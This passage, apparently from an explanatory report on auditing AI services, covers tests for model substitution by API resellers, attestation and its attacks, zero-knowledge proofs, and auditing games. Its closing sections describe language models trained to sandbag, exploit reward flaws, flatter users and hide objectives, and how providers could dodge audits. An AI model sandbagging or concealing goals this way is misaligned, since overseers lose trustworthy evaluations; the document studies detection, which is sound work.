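Next, the auditor corrects for settings that affect the whole batch. She recomputes the scores at every temperature from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the temperature at which their sum is closest to zero. This temperature best accounts for the combined effect of all the provider's settings, and may differ from the provider's real temperature.

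Finally, she counts the answers that still score above 3. To learn how many to expect from an honest provider, she generates answers with her own copy under 16 to 19 configurations, including several penalties, a default system prompt and reduced precision. For each configuration she finds a count that honest batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and she uses the highest of these counts as her threshold. In the main tests, this threshold was between five and eight answers out of 200.

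Mei and colleagues measured the false-alarm rate on 26 real endpoints that appeared honest, 17 serving Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Google's Gemma-4-31B-it. The rate was at most 0.069 on every endpoint and below 0.01 on most. They judged each endpoint honest from its documentation and a short test of whether it applied the temperature setting, so the 26 could include a provider that replaced a very small share of answers.

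To measure the test's power, the researchers mixed answers from the named model with real answers from six cheaper or older models. They tried 16 combinations of substitute, named model and type of request. With 10% of answers replaced and 200 requests, the power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 combinations. The table gives some of the results, including the three weakest.

| Named model and type of answer | Substitute for 10% of answers | Power with 200 requests | Power with 400 requests |
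|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it, short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, short | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

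Qwen3.6-27B is the same size as the named model and is the release just before it, so the two models' answers are hard to tell apart. With long answers, most audits detected the substitution when an outside host served Qwen3.6-27B, but almost none did when the developer's own platform served it, even when the substitute's answers made up a quarter of the total and the auditor sent 400 requests. The developer's serving settings presumably made the older model's answers look more typical of the newer one. Sending more requests does not help if the substitute's answers rarely score above 3.

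With the same range of permitted configurations, neither the MMD test nor the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* had any power to detect 10% substitution in the short-answer tests. The latter method ranks each answer from the service among many that the auditor generates locally and checks whether the ranks are evenly spread. Mei and colleagues adapted both methods themselves and, in the main comparison, gave the MMD test only two answers per prompt, so their own method may have had an advantage. The MMD test still had no power in a separate trial with ten answers per prompt.

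The choice of configurations matters as much as the statistics. When the researchers left penalties out of the set of configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of short-answer audits, apparently because the developer applies a penalty by default. The test also flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of short-answer audits and 99% of long-answer ones. Auditors therefore have reason to ask a flagged provider about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

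### Unofficial resellers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not sell their models everywhere, and many researchers find them expensive, so unofficial resellers also offer access to them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "shadow APIs" for such services, which sell access to well-known models with the reseller's own credentials, get around regional restrictions, and do not document where they send requests.

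The researchers searched the public code that accompanies research papers and found 17 of these services, which 187 papers had used. Of those papers, 116 had been accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals whose identity could not be verified ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had closed by the time of publication, so some of the results may now be impossible to reproduce.

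Zhang and colleagues tested three of the services in depth, checking eight models on each, for a total of 24 endpoints. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends chosen prompts and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. Eleven endpoints matched a model other than the one advertised. On two services, for example, the endpoints advertised as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Another three endpoints matched the advertised model, but the match was unusually weak.

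However, quality fell most at endpoints that passed the fingerprint test. Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, and about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money, though they could not confirm this.

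They therefore distinguish divergence from substitution. Lower accuracy, erratic response times or a failed equality test show that an endpoint behaves differently from the official one, but not why. They report evidence of substitution only where the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and even then they say that the match supports the conclusion without proving it. A mismatch also does not show what the reseller intended, since its own supplier may have deceived it.

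There are other reasons for some caution about the figure of 11. Some of the mismatches point to a more expensive model, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which a dishonest service would have no reason to supply. And where the fingerprint of a model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, its score on a hard mathematics test fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points, far less than expected if a model with nine billion weights had answered the questions. The services may have sent different prompts to different models, or the fingerprints may have been wrong.

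Studies disagree about how often LLMmap makes such mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 3% in a controlled trial, but they did so by repeatedly testing only three honest endpoints. Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints. Out of 24 honest endpoints, LLMmap would on average wrongly flag fewer than one at the first rate and seven or eight at the second. The higher rate is less likely in Zhang and colleagues' set-up, because LLMmap correctly identified all eight models when they queried the official APIs. The evidence that the resellers' answers diverged is much stronger than the evidence for the number of substitutions.

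This divergence can mislead a safety audit. When a jailbreak reversed the characters in a request, the official Gemini-2.5-flash gave answers that scored 0.90 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, while answers obtained through the resellers scored about 0.67. An auditor who tested through the resellers to save money would have reported that Google's model was safer than it is.

### Closed models without a reference copy

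An auditor of an open-weight model can run the model herself. API-TAIL depends on this because it needs the named model's probability for every token. For a closed model, the best available reference is usually the developer's official API. An auditor can compare a reseller's answers with the official API's, but she has to pay for both and cannot reproduce the permitted configurations herself.

Fang and colleagues designed KBF (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting) to test whether a service runs the model it names. It relies on facts so obscure that the model can barely recall them or consistently gets them wrong. The auditor prompts the official API for obscure numerical facts, then asks about each one several times with different wording and settings. She keeps the questions that always get the same number, right or wrong. A different model is unlikely to repeat the same errors.

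She then puts the questions to the official API again to measure how often it disagrees with its earlier answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, this was 4.3% of the time. She takes a cautious upper limit on that rate and flags a reseller if it disagrees significantly more often. In tests with 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, and wrongly flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. It also stayed accurate in the trials with changed prompts and settings in which the MMD test failed. Partial substitution is harder to detect. For two rounds of questions to catch a reseller 95% of the time, it had to divert between 15% and 34% of requests to a budget model, depending on the pair of models.

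The method flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six real resale platforms, six of them for Claude models. One platform's Opus 4.6 disagreed with the official answers 47.9% of the time. Seven platforms offered Opus 4.6 at two prices; the cheaper version failed on five platforms and the more expensive version on one. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between price and loss of accuracy, but they compared 24 endpoints across different models and sellers, which makes a link harder to see.

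A reseller that recognises an auditor's questions can forward them to the official API and answer everyone else with a cheaper model. Fang and colleagues therefore designed their questions so that an auditor can replace them with new ones or rephrase them as ordinary requests. *AgentProv* (2026) fingerprints agents by their choice of tools. It puts a model in situations where it must choose a tool, and compares how often it picks each one with the choices of a trusted reference. The method told the two models apart in all 630 pairs its developers tried.

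None of this helps when the service in doubt is the developer's own, because the official API is then also the reference. An auditor can compare the service only with its own past. In *How is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March 2023 to 51% in June. They attributed part of the drop to the later version being less likely to work step by step when asked. OpenAI had updated the model it offered as "GPT-4", so an audit from the spring no longer described what customers were getting in the summer. Dated versions have since made such updates easier to avoid.

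Requesting a dated version of a model does not protect against serving faults. In August 2025, misrouting affected a far larger share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own API than on Amazon's Bedrock, where it peaked at 0.18%. An equality test comparing the two could have found a real difference and suggested substitution, although the weights were the same. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server, so auditors with different accounts could have reached opposite conclusions. Anthropic states that it never lowers a model's quality because of demand or server load. Its account of the faults is detailed and unflattering, which lends it some credibility, but no outsider could have checked it by sending queries.

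A product can also get worse while its API stays the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and added a system prompt instruction to keep answers short. That instruction alone lowered scores on one evaluation by 3%. An auditor testing Claude Code might have suspected a cheaper model, even though tests of the same models through the API would have found nothing wrong.

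An auditor who will need reference answers from a closed model has to collect them in advance. An outside evaluator who tests a model before release can save several hundred answers to ordinary prompts and later put the same prompts to the public service, preferably from an account that the provider does not associate with her. Matching answers would be evidence that customers are getting something close to what she tested. If the answers differ, the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a fault, and she would need the developer's records or proof from the machine of what it ran to tell which.

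## Proving to an outsider what a remote machine computed

Some methods provide evidence about the calculation itself. Special hardware can sign a statement about the software it has loaded, the provider can attach a mathematical proof to its answer, or someone who holds the weights can repeat the calculation.

The auditor in the earlier example sent 1,000 pairs of job applications to a company hosting Heron 2 and found bias against women. Suppose the model's weights are closed, each request was 1,024 tokens long, and she asked for a yes or no at temperature zero. Heron 2's developer replies that the host must have run a cheaper model. The auditor now needs evidence of which model gave the 2,000 answers.

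### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields the programs and data inside it from everyone else, including the machine's owner. Through remote attestation, it can also tell an outsider what it has loaded. NVIDIA offers this technology on its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre chips. With attestation, the audit would go like this:

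1. When the host starts the machine, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The serving program then hashes Heron 2's weights as it loads them.
2. The auditor sends a random number. The hardware puts it into a report with the hashes and signs the report with a private key that never leaves the chip. The random number shows that the report is not an old one.
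3. The report also contains a key for an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE, so the host cannot quietly pass her questions to another machine.
4. The auditor checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones she expects. If they match, she sends the applications.

To check an attestation, an outsider has to know which hashes to expect. She can work out the software's hash if the code is public. For closed weights, the developer has to publish a hash, or an evaluator who tested the model before release has to record one. Cai and colleagues therefore say that attestation needs open-source serving software and some way to distribute or verify model hashes.

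Running a model in a TEE slows it modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one H100, a Hopper chip, with and without a TEE. The TEE reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 requests at once (from 971 to 943 tokens per second) and by 15.4% with one request at a time. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites another team's figure of about 20% for the H100. A test on one chip may understate the slowdown for a large model, which runs on several chips that must also protect the data they exchange.

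A bigger obstacle is that attestation on these NVIDIA chips does not extend to Google's or Amazon's AI chips, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. Anthropic, for example, has run Claude on all three companies' chips, so it could use this attestation for only some copies of its model.

Attestation also replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip maker. Song says this means trusting the maker's root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through such things as timing or power use. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using equipment costing less than $1,000. They recovered keys that sign attestation reports, and a provider with such a key could attest to running software it was not running. Chip makers generally do not promise that their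 chips will resist someone with physical access to the machine, but in an audit the party under suspicion often owns the machine or rents it from a company that does.

A TEE can also protect the auditor's questions. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes "attestable audits", which run a safety benchmark inside a TEE so that outsiders can check which model was tested, under what conditions, and whether anyone altered the results. With suitable settings, the provider would not see the questions. CAISI could have used such an audit to keep its unpublished programming tasks from the makers of the closed American models.

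### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider show an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The provider first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that prevents the provider from changing them later. For each answer, it proves that the committed weights produce that answer from that question. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting any hardware.

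In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) identify three main building blocks of these proofs: commitments, lookups and a method called sumcheck. Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of long sums, and sumcheck lets an auditor verify a sum without adding it up.

Suppose the provider has committed to a table of four numbers, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and claims that they add up to 10. The formula

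g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y

gives the four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The provider adds up the two values of y and sends the result, 3 + 4x. The auditor checks that this gives 3 at x = 0 and 7 at x = 1, which add up to 10. She then picks a random number, say x = 5, where the formula gives 23. The provider sends g(5, y), which is 11 + y, and she checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 12, add up to 23. She picks another random number, y = 7, and asks for the single value g(5, 7). The commitment forces the provider to give the true value, 18, which matches 11 + 7.

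If the provider had claimed a total of 11, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round, such as 3 + 5x. Two different lines meet at most once, and real systems pick x from an enormous range, so the auditor would almost certainly pick a value where the false line differs from the true one. The provider would then need another false formula to stay consistent, and its last one would contradict the committed table. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds.

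For steps that are not sums, such as exponentials, the provider proves that every pair of input and output appears in an agreed lookup table. It can also derive the random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, which lets anyone check the finished proof later.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents ZkAudit, an early audit system of this kind. The developer commits to its training data and final weights, and proves batch by batch that training on the data produced the weights. An auditor can then ask for any function of the data and weights, such as a check for copyrighted images, and the developer returns the result with a proof.

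The researchers used ZkAudit to check whether a film recommender was suppressing a particular film by estimating the film's position in the ranking. An estimate to within five percentage points took 600 samples and cost $0.42, and one to within a single point took 14,979 samples and cost $10.59. A copyright check on a collection of flower pictures cost $108. The most expensive audit cost $8,456 and involved training the recommender twice to see how a change would affect its recommendations. These models were tiny compared with today's language models. ZkAudit also reveals a model's architecture, though not its weights.

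The same approach can support a claimed test result. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves how well a committed model performs on inputs that an auditor chooses. For a model with 13 billion weights and a 512-token challenge, proving the operations that the method covers took 131 seconds.

### How large a model can a provider prove?

Proving is slow partly because AI chips do fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on whole numbers. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, counts about 600 billion committed values for one text of 16,384 tokens. Even so, provers have become much faster.

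| System | Weights in the model | Text in one proof | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds on one A100 |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds on one RTX PRO 6000 |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400.7 billion, with 16.15 billion used per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on one H100, averaged over batches of 24 |

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., late 2025) repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days, because each new token would need its own proof. Solberg's system instead proves the whole answer at once, including how the model sampled its tokens and why it stopped. A proof covering 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents in rented computing, is 135 mebibytes in size and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal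 a closed model's weights, so Solberg intends the current version for open-weight models.

FlashProve, which Anthropic published in November 2026, hides the model's weights. It proved answers from Llama 4 Maverick, the largest model for which any of these systems has produced a proof. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers a single token, the model's most likely next token after a given text. That would suit the Heron 2 audit, where each answer is one word. If Heron 2 were about as large as Maverick, proving all 2,000 answers would take one H100 about five hours, and the proofs would fill 38 gigabytes. Song puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary server needs to process the same text, so at that size an ordinary server would process the audit's text in three to four minutes.

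However, the proof covers a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, which sometimes gives different answers. FlashProve's version chose a different token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. An honest host that served the 16-bit model could not prove the answers on which the two versions disagree. In the Heron 2 audit, the versions are most likely to disagree on close decisions, where changing a name is also most likely to change the answer.

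The host could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone. Solberg wrote software for this, and when handling 32 requests at once, it produced tokens at 79% of the speed of a standard 8-bit version. For two Qwen3 models, the whole-number version scored within 1.6 points of the original on a test of general knowledge. But on ordinary text, the whole-number version of the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 chose a different token from the original at about 14% of positions.

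Song's system, FlashProve-Next, lets the provider serve the model in ordinary arithmetic. The system then proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation stayed within the expected rounding error. By default, it can miss a provider that falsifies just under half of the calculation. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation would take about 6.6 times as many samples. Proving a response from a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

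*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also proves only part of the work. It divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 chunks, committed to the values at every chunk boundary and proved five chunks, three of them chosen at random. The proofs took 1,259 seconds for a text of at most eight tokens. A provider that falsified half the chunks would pass the three random checks about one time in eight, and one that falsified a single chunk would nearly always pass them.

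### Re-running a sample of requests

Someone who holds the weights can check an answer by running the model again. She gives the model the question and the answer together, and it computes its scores for every position in one pass instead of generating the answer one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generation does.

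The two runs rarely match exactly, because of rounding. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen3-235B, always choosing the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. So a verifier has to decide how much difference to allow.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the provider saves a fingerprint of the model's activations every 32 tokens. The fingerprint contains the 128 largest values in the last hidden layer, because rounding disturbs large values least. Stored as a polynomial, it takes up 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the layer's full output. The verifier computes the same values and rejects the answer if too many differ by too much. In the researchers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or precision, with no false alarms across different chips.

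Karvonen and colleagues found that TOPLOC's fixed thresholds failed to detect small changes such as quantisation. They also point out that a fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write the answer with another model and then run the right one over it once to get the fingerprint.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, checks the choice of tokens. Many services pick each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest total:

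total for token i = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's score, T the temperature and gᵢ the noise. If the provider and the verifier start from the same random seed, they get the same noise. Heron 2 began its Portuguese greeting with "Bom" 93% of the time and "Olá" 4% of the time, so at T = 1 the two scores differ by 3.15. Suppose the seed gives "Bom" noise of 0.2 and "Olá" noise of 2.1. Counting the score of "Olá" as zero, the totals are 3.35 and 2.1, and the model should answer "Bom". If the provider returned "Olá", the gap of 1.25 would count as evidence against it. Rounding normally explains only small gaps.

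In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. Token-DiFR could distinguish a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler way of saving memory, which is to store the model's working memory of earlier text at 8 bits. A variant that compares compressed activations detected 4-bit quantisation from just two tokens. With one of the three models, the standard score missed a change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 because of differences between honest machines.

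The provider has to disclose how it samples tokens and let customers set the seed. At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise, so anyone can already check a host of an open-weight model this way. A dishonest host could evade the check by running the right model only for requests at temperature zero.

Both methods require the weights, which the auditor of a closed model does not have. Guo and colleagues instead have the provider re-run its answers in a way that it cannot falsify. The provider commits in advance to a full-precision version of its model. With every answer, it returns a commitment to a record of the choices the model made. The auditor sends requests like any other customer and identifies herself only after the answers arrive. The provider must then prove how far the recorded run was from the full-precision model.

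For Llama-3-70B, the two sets of token probabilities differed by more than 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the provider was honest. The share rose to 1.7% with 8-bit weights and 11% when an 8-billion-weight model replaced the original. At a false-alarm rate that the researchers put below one in 100,000, auditing a single request detected a smaller model 42% to 99% of the time and 8-bit weights 1.3% to 10.3% of the time. If a provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, then at the lowest of these rates an auditor would need to check about 70 requests to have a 95% chance of catching a smaller model, and about 2,300 to have the same chance of catching 8-bit weights.

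Keeping the records reduced throughput by 1% or less, but checking an audited request took 400 to 900 times as long as answering it. The false-alarm rate is an extrapolation, since the researchers tested only a few thousand honest requests. They promise in their abstract to do without trusted hardware, but their prototype ran the check inside an Intel TEE, so its results depend on the kind of hardware that TEE.fail attacks.

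The same check could expose false bills. Customers often pay for reasoning tokens they never see and so cannot count. Guo and colleagues argue mathematically that an inflated count would be detectable in the same way as a substituted model, but they did not test this.

### The Heron 2 audit by each method

| | Attestation | Zero-knowledge proof | Re-running |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Software and weights with the expected hashes gave the answers | A whole-number version of the committed model gives each answer | Heron 2 gives nearly the same answers, within rounding error |
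| Who must cooperate | The host, the chip maker and whoever supplies the hashes | The host, and the developer to confirm the commitment | Someone trusted who holds the weights |
| What it costs | 3% to 20% of throughput | About five hours on one H100, and 38 gigabytes of proofs | One pass over two million tokens, probably a few dollars |
| What stays unproved | That nobody tampered with the hardware | What the ordinary version would have answered | Changes too small to tell from rounding |

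The developer disputes the result only after the audit, when it is too late for attestation unless the auditor checked and kept the signed report before she sent the applications. The other two methods can work on saved questions and answers. Re-running is the cheapest, but the developer has an interest in the result, so a regulator's laboratory with a copy of the weights would be a better choice to do it. The 2,000 one-word answers may be too little evidence to rule out a quantised copy, because a model that assigns one answer a high probability gives the same word at either precision.

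*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits that must not depend on trust in hardware, and sampling for services with heavy traffic. This makes sense because five hours of computing is reasonable for settling a discrimination complaint but too long for answering a routine question.

### What a valid proof does not cover

If the evidence shows that Heron 2 gave the answers, the developer can no longer blame the host. But it shows only which calculation produced them, and would be just as valid for a fair model, a biased one or one with a hidden backdoor. The dishonest contractor that Goldwasser and colleagues describe could commit to its backdoored loan model and give a valid proof that the model made each decision. ZkAudit also covers training, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues state that it does not protect against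 manipulated training data.

A proof also covers only the parts of the serving stack that its designers included. If the host's input filter runs on a separate machine, a report on the model's server does not describe the filter. FlashProve-Next covers hidden system prompts and hidden reasoning, but its first version leaves out separate classifiers and another model's summaries of the reasoning.

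Evidence about the auditor's requests may not apply to other customers' requests. A host could attest one server, send auditors there and run a cheaper model for everyone else. Guo and colleagues' method deals with this by keeping the auditor anonymous until she has her answers, so it fails if the host recognises her account. A host could instead give every customer a signed attestation report or a proof. Attestation takes little enough computing power for that where the hardware supports it, but proving every answer with FlashProve at its present speed would take many times more computing power than the service itself.

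## What access to the inside adds to an audit

A host can prove that Heron 2 rejected an application without anyone learning why. Researchers and practising auditors disagree about whether an auditor needs to know why, and experimental results are mixed on how much access to the weights would help her.

### A dispute about black-box audits

In 2024 Casper and colleagues set out five limits of black-box access. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms without looking inside them, answered all five that February in *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on her blog, mathbabe.

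| Limit of black-box access | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and have to guess which ones matter | She doesn't guess, because she uses all the records she can get of how the system treated real people |
| They cannot study the parts of a system separately | True, but an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, not where |
| Results can mislead, since a system can pass tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
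| Explanations based on queries alone are often unreliable | True, because explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense |
| The findings give little help in fixing a failure | True, but an auditor who also does the repairs has a conflict of interest |

O'Neil accepts three of the five points but denies that they are flaws. For example, she argues that if an algorithm from the healthcare company Optum treats black patients badly, the auditor's job is to show that it does, and finding the cause is up to whoever repairs the algorithm.

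Her answer to the first point relies on more than queries, because the records must come from the company that uses the algorithm or from a regulator that insists on seeing them. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, which an ordinary API customer does not have. Records also exist only once a system is in use, so a new language model has none before its release. After release, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations could easily be missing from the part of the records an auditor sees.

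The two sides are therefore partly answering different questions. O'Neil wants to know whether a system is harming people now, and the best evidence is the decisions it has already made about them. Casper and colleagues also want to know whether a model has a rare or dormant failure, which might appear only after an unusual input or a little further training. Past decisions are weak evidence of such failures, and the proofs about hidden triggers show that in the worst case new queries are no better.

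They disagree about the third point. If a lender's model treats men and women alike in every test, its reasoning has not yet hurt anyone. But the next applicants may differ from the last ones, and Casper and colleagues warn that a provider that knows the tests can adjust its answers to suit them. Reliable knowledge of the model's reasoning would help with both problems. O'Neil doubts that anyone can have such knowledge, and the experiments since then address that doubt more than her view of what an audit is for.

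### What each kind of access makes possible

Gradients speed up the search for inputs that make a model fail. An auditor who can only query the model changes an input, looks at the answer and tries again. Gradients let her calculate how to change every pixel of a picture at once to push the answer towards an error. Text is harder because words can't be changed by small amounts, but gradients can still help her choose which words to replace. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, so someone trying plausible wordings would be unlikely to find them.

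An auditor without a model's weights can sometimes find attacks on it by computing them on an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both closed models, were prompts that researchers had computed this way. The method finds only the weaknesses that the closed model shares with the open-weight one.

An auditor with full access can change the model's activations directly, as Angell and colleagues did to make harmful answers more common and so easier to count. Good behavior under such changes gives stronger assurance than good answers to prompts alone. If the model misbehaves, the auditor still has to find out whether any real input could produce those activations.

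Interpretability tools are used to study what a model's internal values, or activations, represent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. By querying it, she can find examples where it panders and examples where it doesn't. With access to the activations, she could train a classifier to predict from them whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier could do this, it would be stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't pander. But a capable language model's activations will probably encode such an obvious clue, in which case the classifier would show only that the information is present, not whether it affects the chatbot's answers.

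Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has trained a model not to show, because this training often leaves the abilities in place and a few new examples can bring them back. These abilities matter most if the model's weights might leak or if the provider lets customers fine-tune it.

Development records can alert an auditor to problems she would not have thought to test for. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from a narrow group, she can look for that group's biases. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. The developer's test results show her what it has already tested, and its code can save her a long search for working fine-tuning settings.

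Casper and colleagues survey what auditors can do with each kind of access, but do not measure how much more auditors find when they have greater access. Later studies have tried to measure this, usually by planting a flaw in a model and counting how often an auditor finds it.

### Planted flaws in clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested what an audit could find using queries alone. They trained eight models on data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients to predict death or disability from 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure. They made 24 flawed copies. Some underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. The subgroup flaw lowered the log-odds by 1, which turns a predicted risk of 50%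 into 27%.

The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could write code that sent the model large batches of invented patients, but it received only the predictions. It was told which three kinds of problem to look for, but not that anyone had planted one. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three failures were on the model with the smallest of the reversed effects. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws, but they wrote it knowing what kinds of flaw to expect and gave it a list of established risk factors.

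GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check the researchers had fixed in advance. Most of those described something real that was too small to count, such as one of the many small steps in a model built from decision trees. But 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. When a model did have a planted flaw, that flaw nearly always came first in the list, and anyone with query access can check the rest, so the false alarms waste time more than they mislead.

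Having the weights made little difference to how well GPT-6 Astra could describe a model. In each run, it wrote a formula that imitated the model's predictions, and Liu and Yang measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. For two neural networks without planted flaws, R² averaged 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 with queries alone. Liu and Yang did not test whether the weights helped GPT-6 Astra find planted flaws in these models.

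A companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), tested what access to a network's weights adds to an audit, using simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. One network had learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took them home to die. With a tool for running calculations, GPT-6 Astra found this group in all six runs, three with the weights and three with only the predictions. Its one false alarm on an unbiased version of the network came from a run with the weights.

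The calculator helped GPT-6 Astra much more than access to the weights did. When it read the weights as text, without any tool, it recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. On networks with 3,457 weights, it was unreliable and found one of the two kinds of relationship in only one run out of three. With the calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did as well when it had access only to predictions.

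Repairing a network requires the weights, and GPT-6 Astra did worst on this task. Its best attempts corrected most of the error for the women farmers but also shifted the predictions for everyone else. A simple script did slightly better in a fifth of a second. Casper and colleagues are right that queries give little help with repairs, but repairs were still difficult with the weights.

These results support O'Neil's view for models of this kind, though the conditions favoured queries. The networks in the companion study had at most 20 inputs, and Kimi K3 has about seventy million times as many weights as the largest of them. The flaws were also common: each subgroup in the stroke study covered 6% to 13% of patients, so about fifty patients chosen at random would almost certainly include someone from it. The auditor could also send thousands of queries at once. Liu and Yang contrast this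 with a study of radiotherapy networks, in which an auditor with few requests and no calculator did worse than one that read the weights. They suggest that the number of queries and the amount of computation available to the auditor determine the outcome.

### Language models with something to hide

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. Marks and colleagues ran an early one in 2025, using a language model they had trained to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams with different levels of access examined the model and three found the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck, and nobody can repeat the game with people who know the answer.

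In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five language models, made some of them underperform on purpose, and gave the honest ones odd habits to cause false alarms. The other team first spent up to 160 person-hours using prompts and probes of the models' activations, and classified only one of the five correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

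The probes picked out one sandbagging model, but they also raised false alarms, and the auditors could not tell which signals to trust. Fine-tuning worked better: training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the hidden ability in every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This may not matter to an evaluator who only needs to know what a model can do, since fine-tuning gives a more reliable score in either case. The researchers caution that models that sandbag for their own reasons might resist fine-tuning more than these did.

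Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent so they could repeat the game thousands of times. They trained 56 copies of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the copies not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right.

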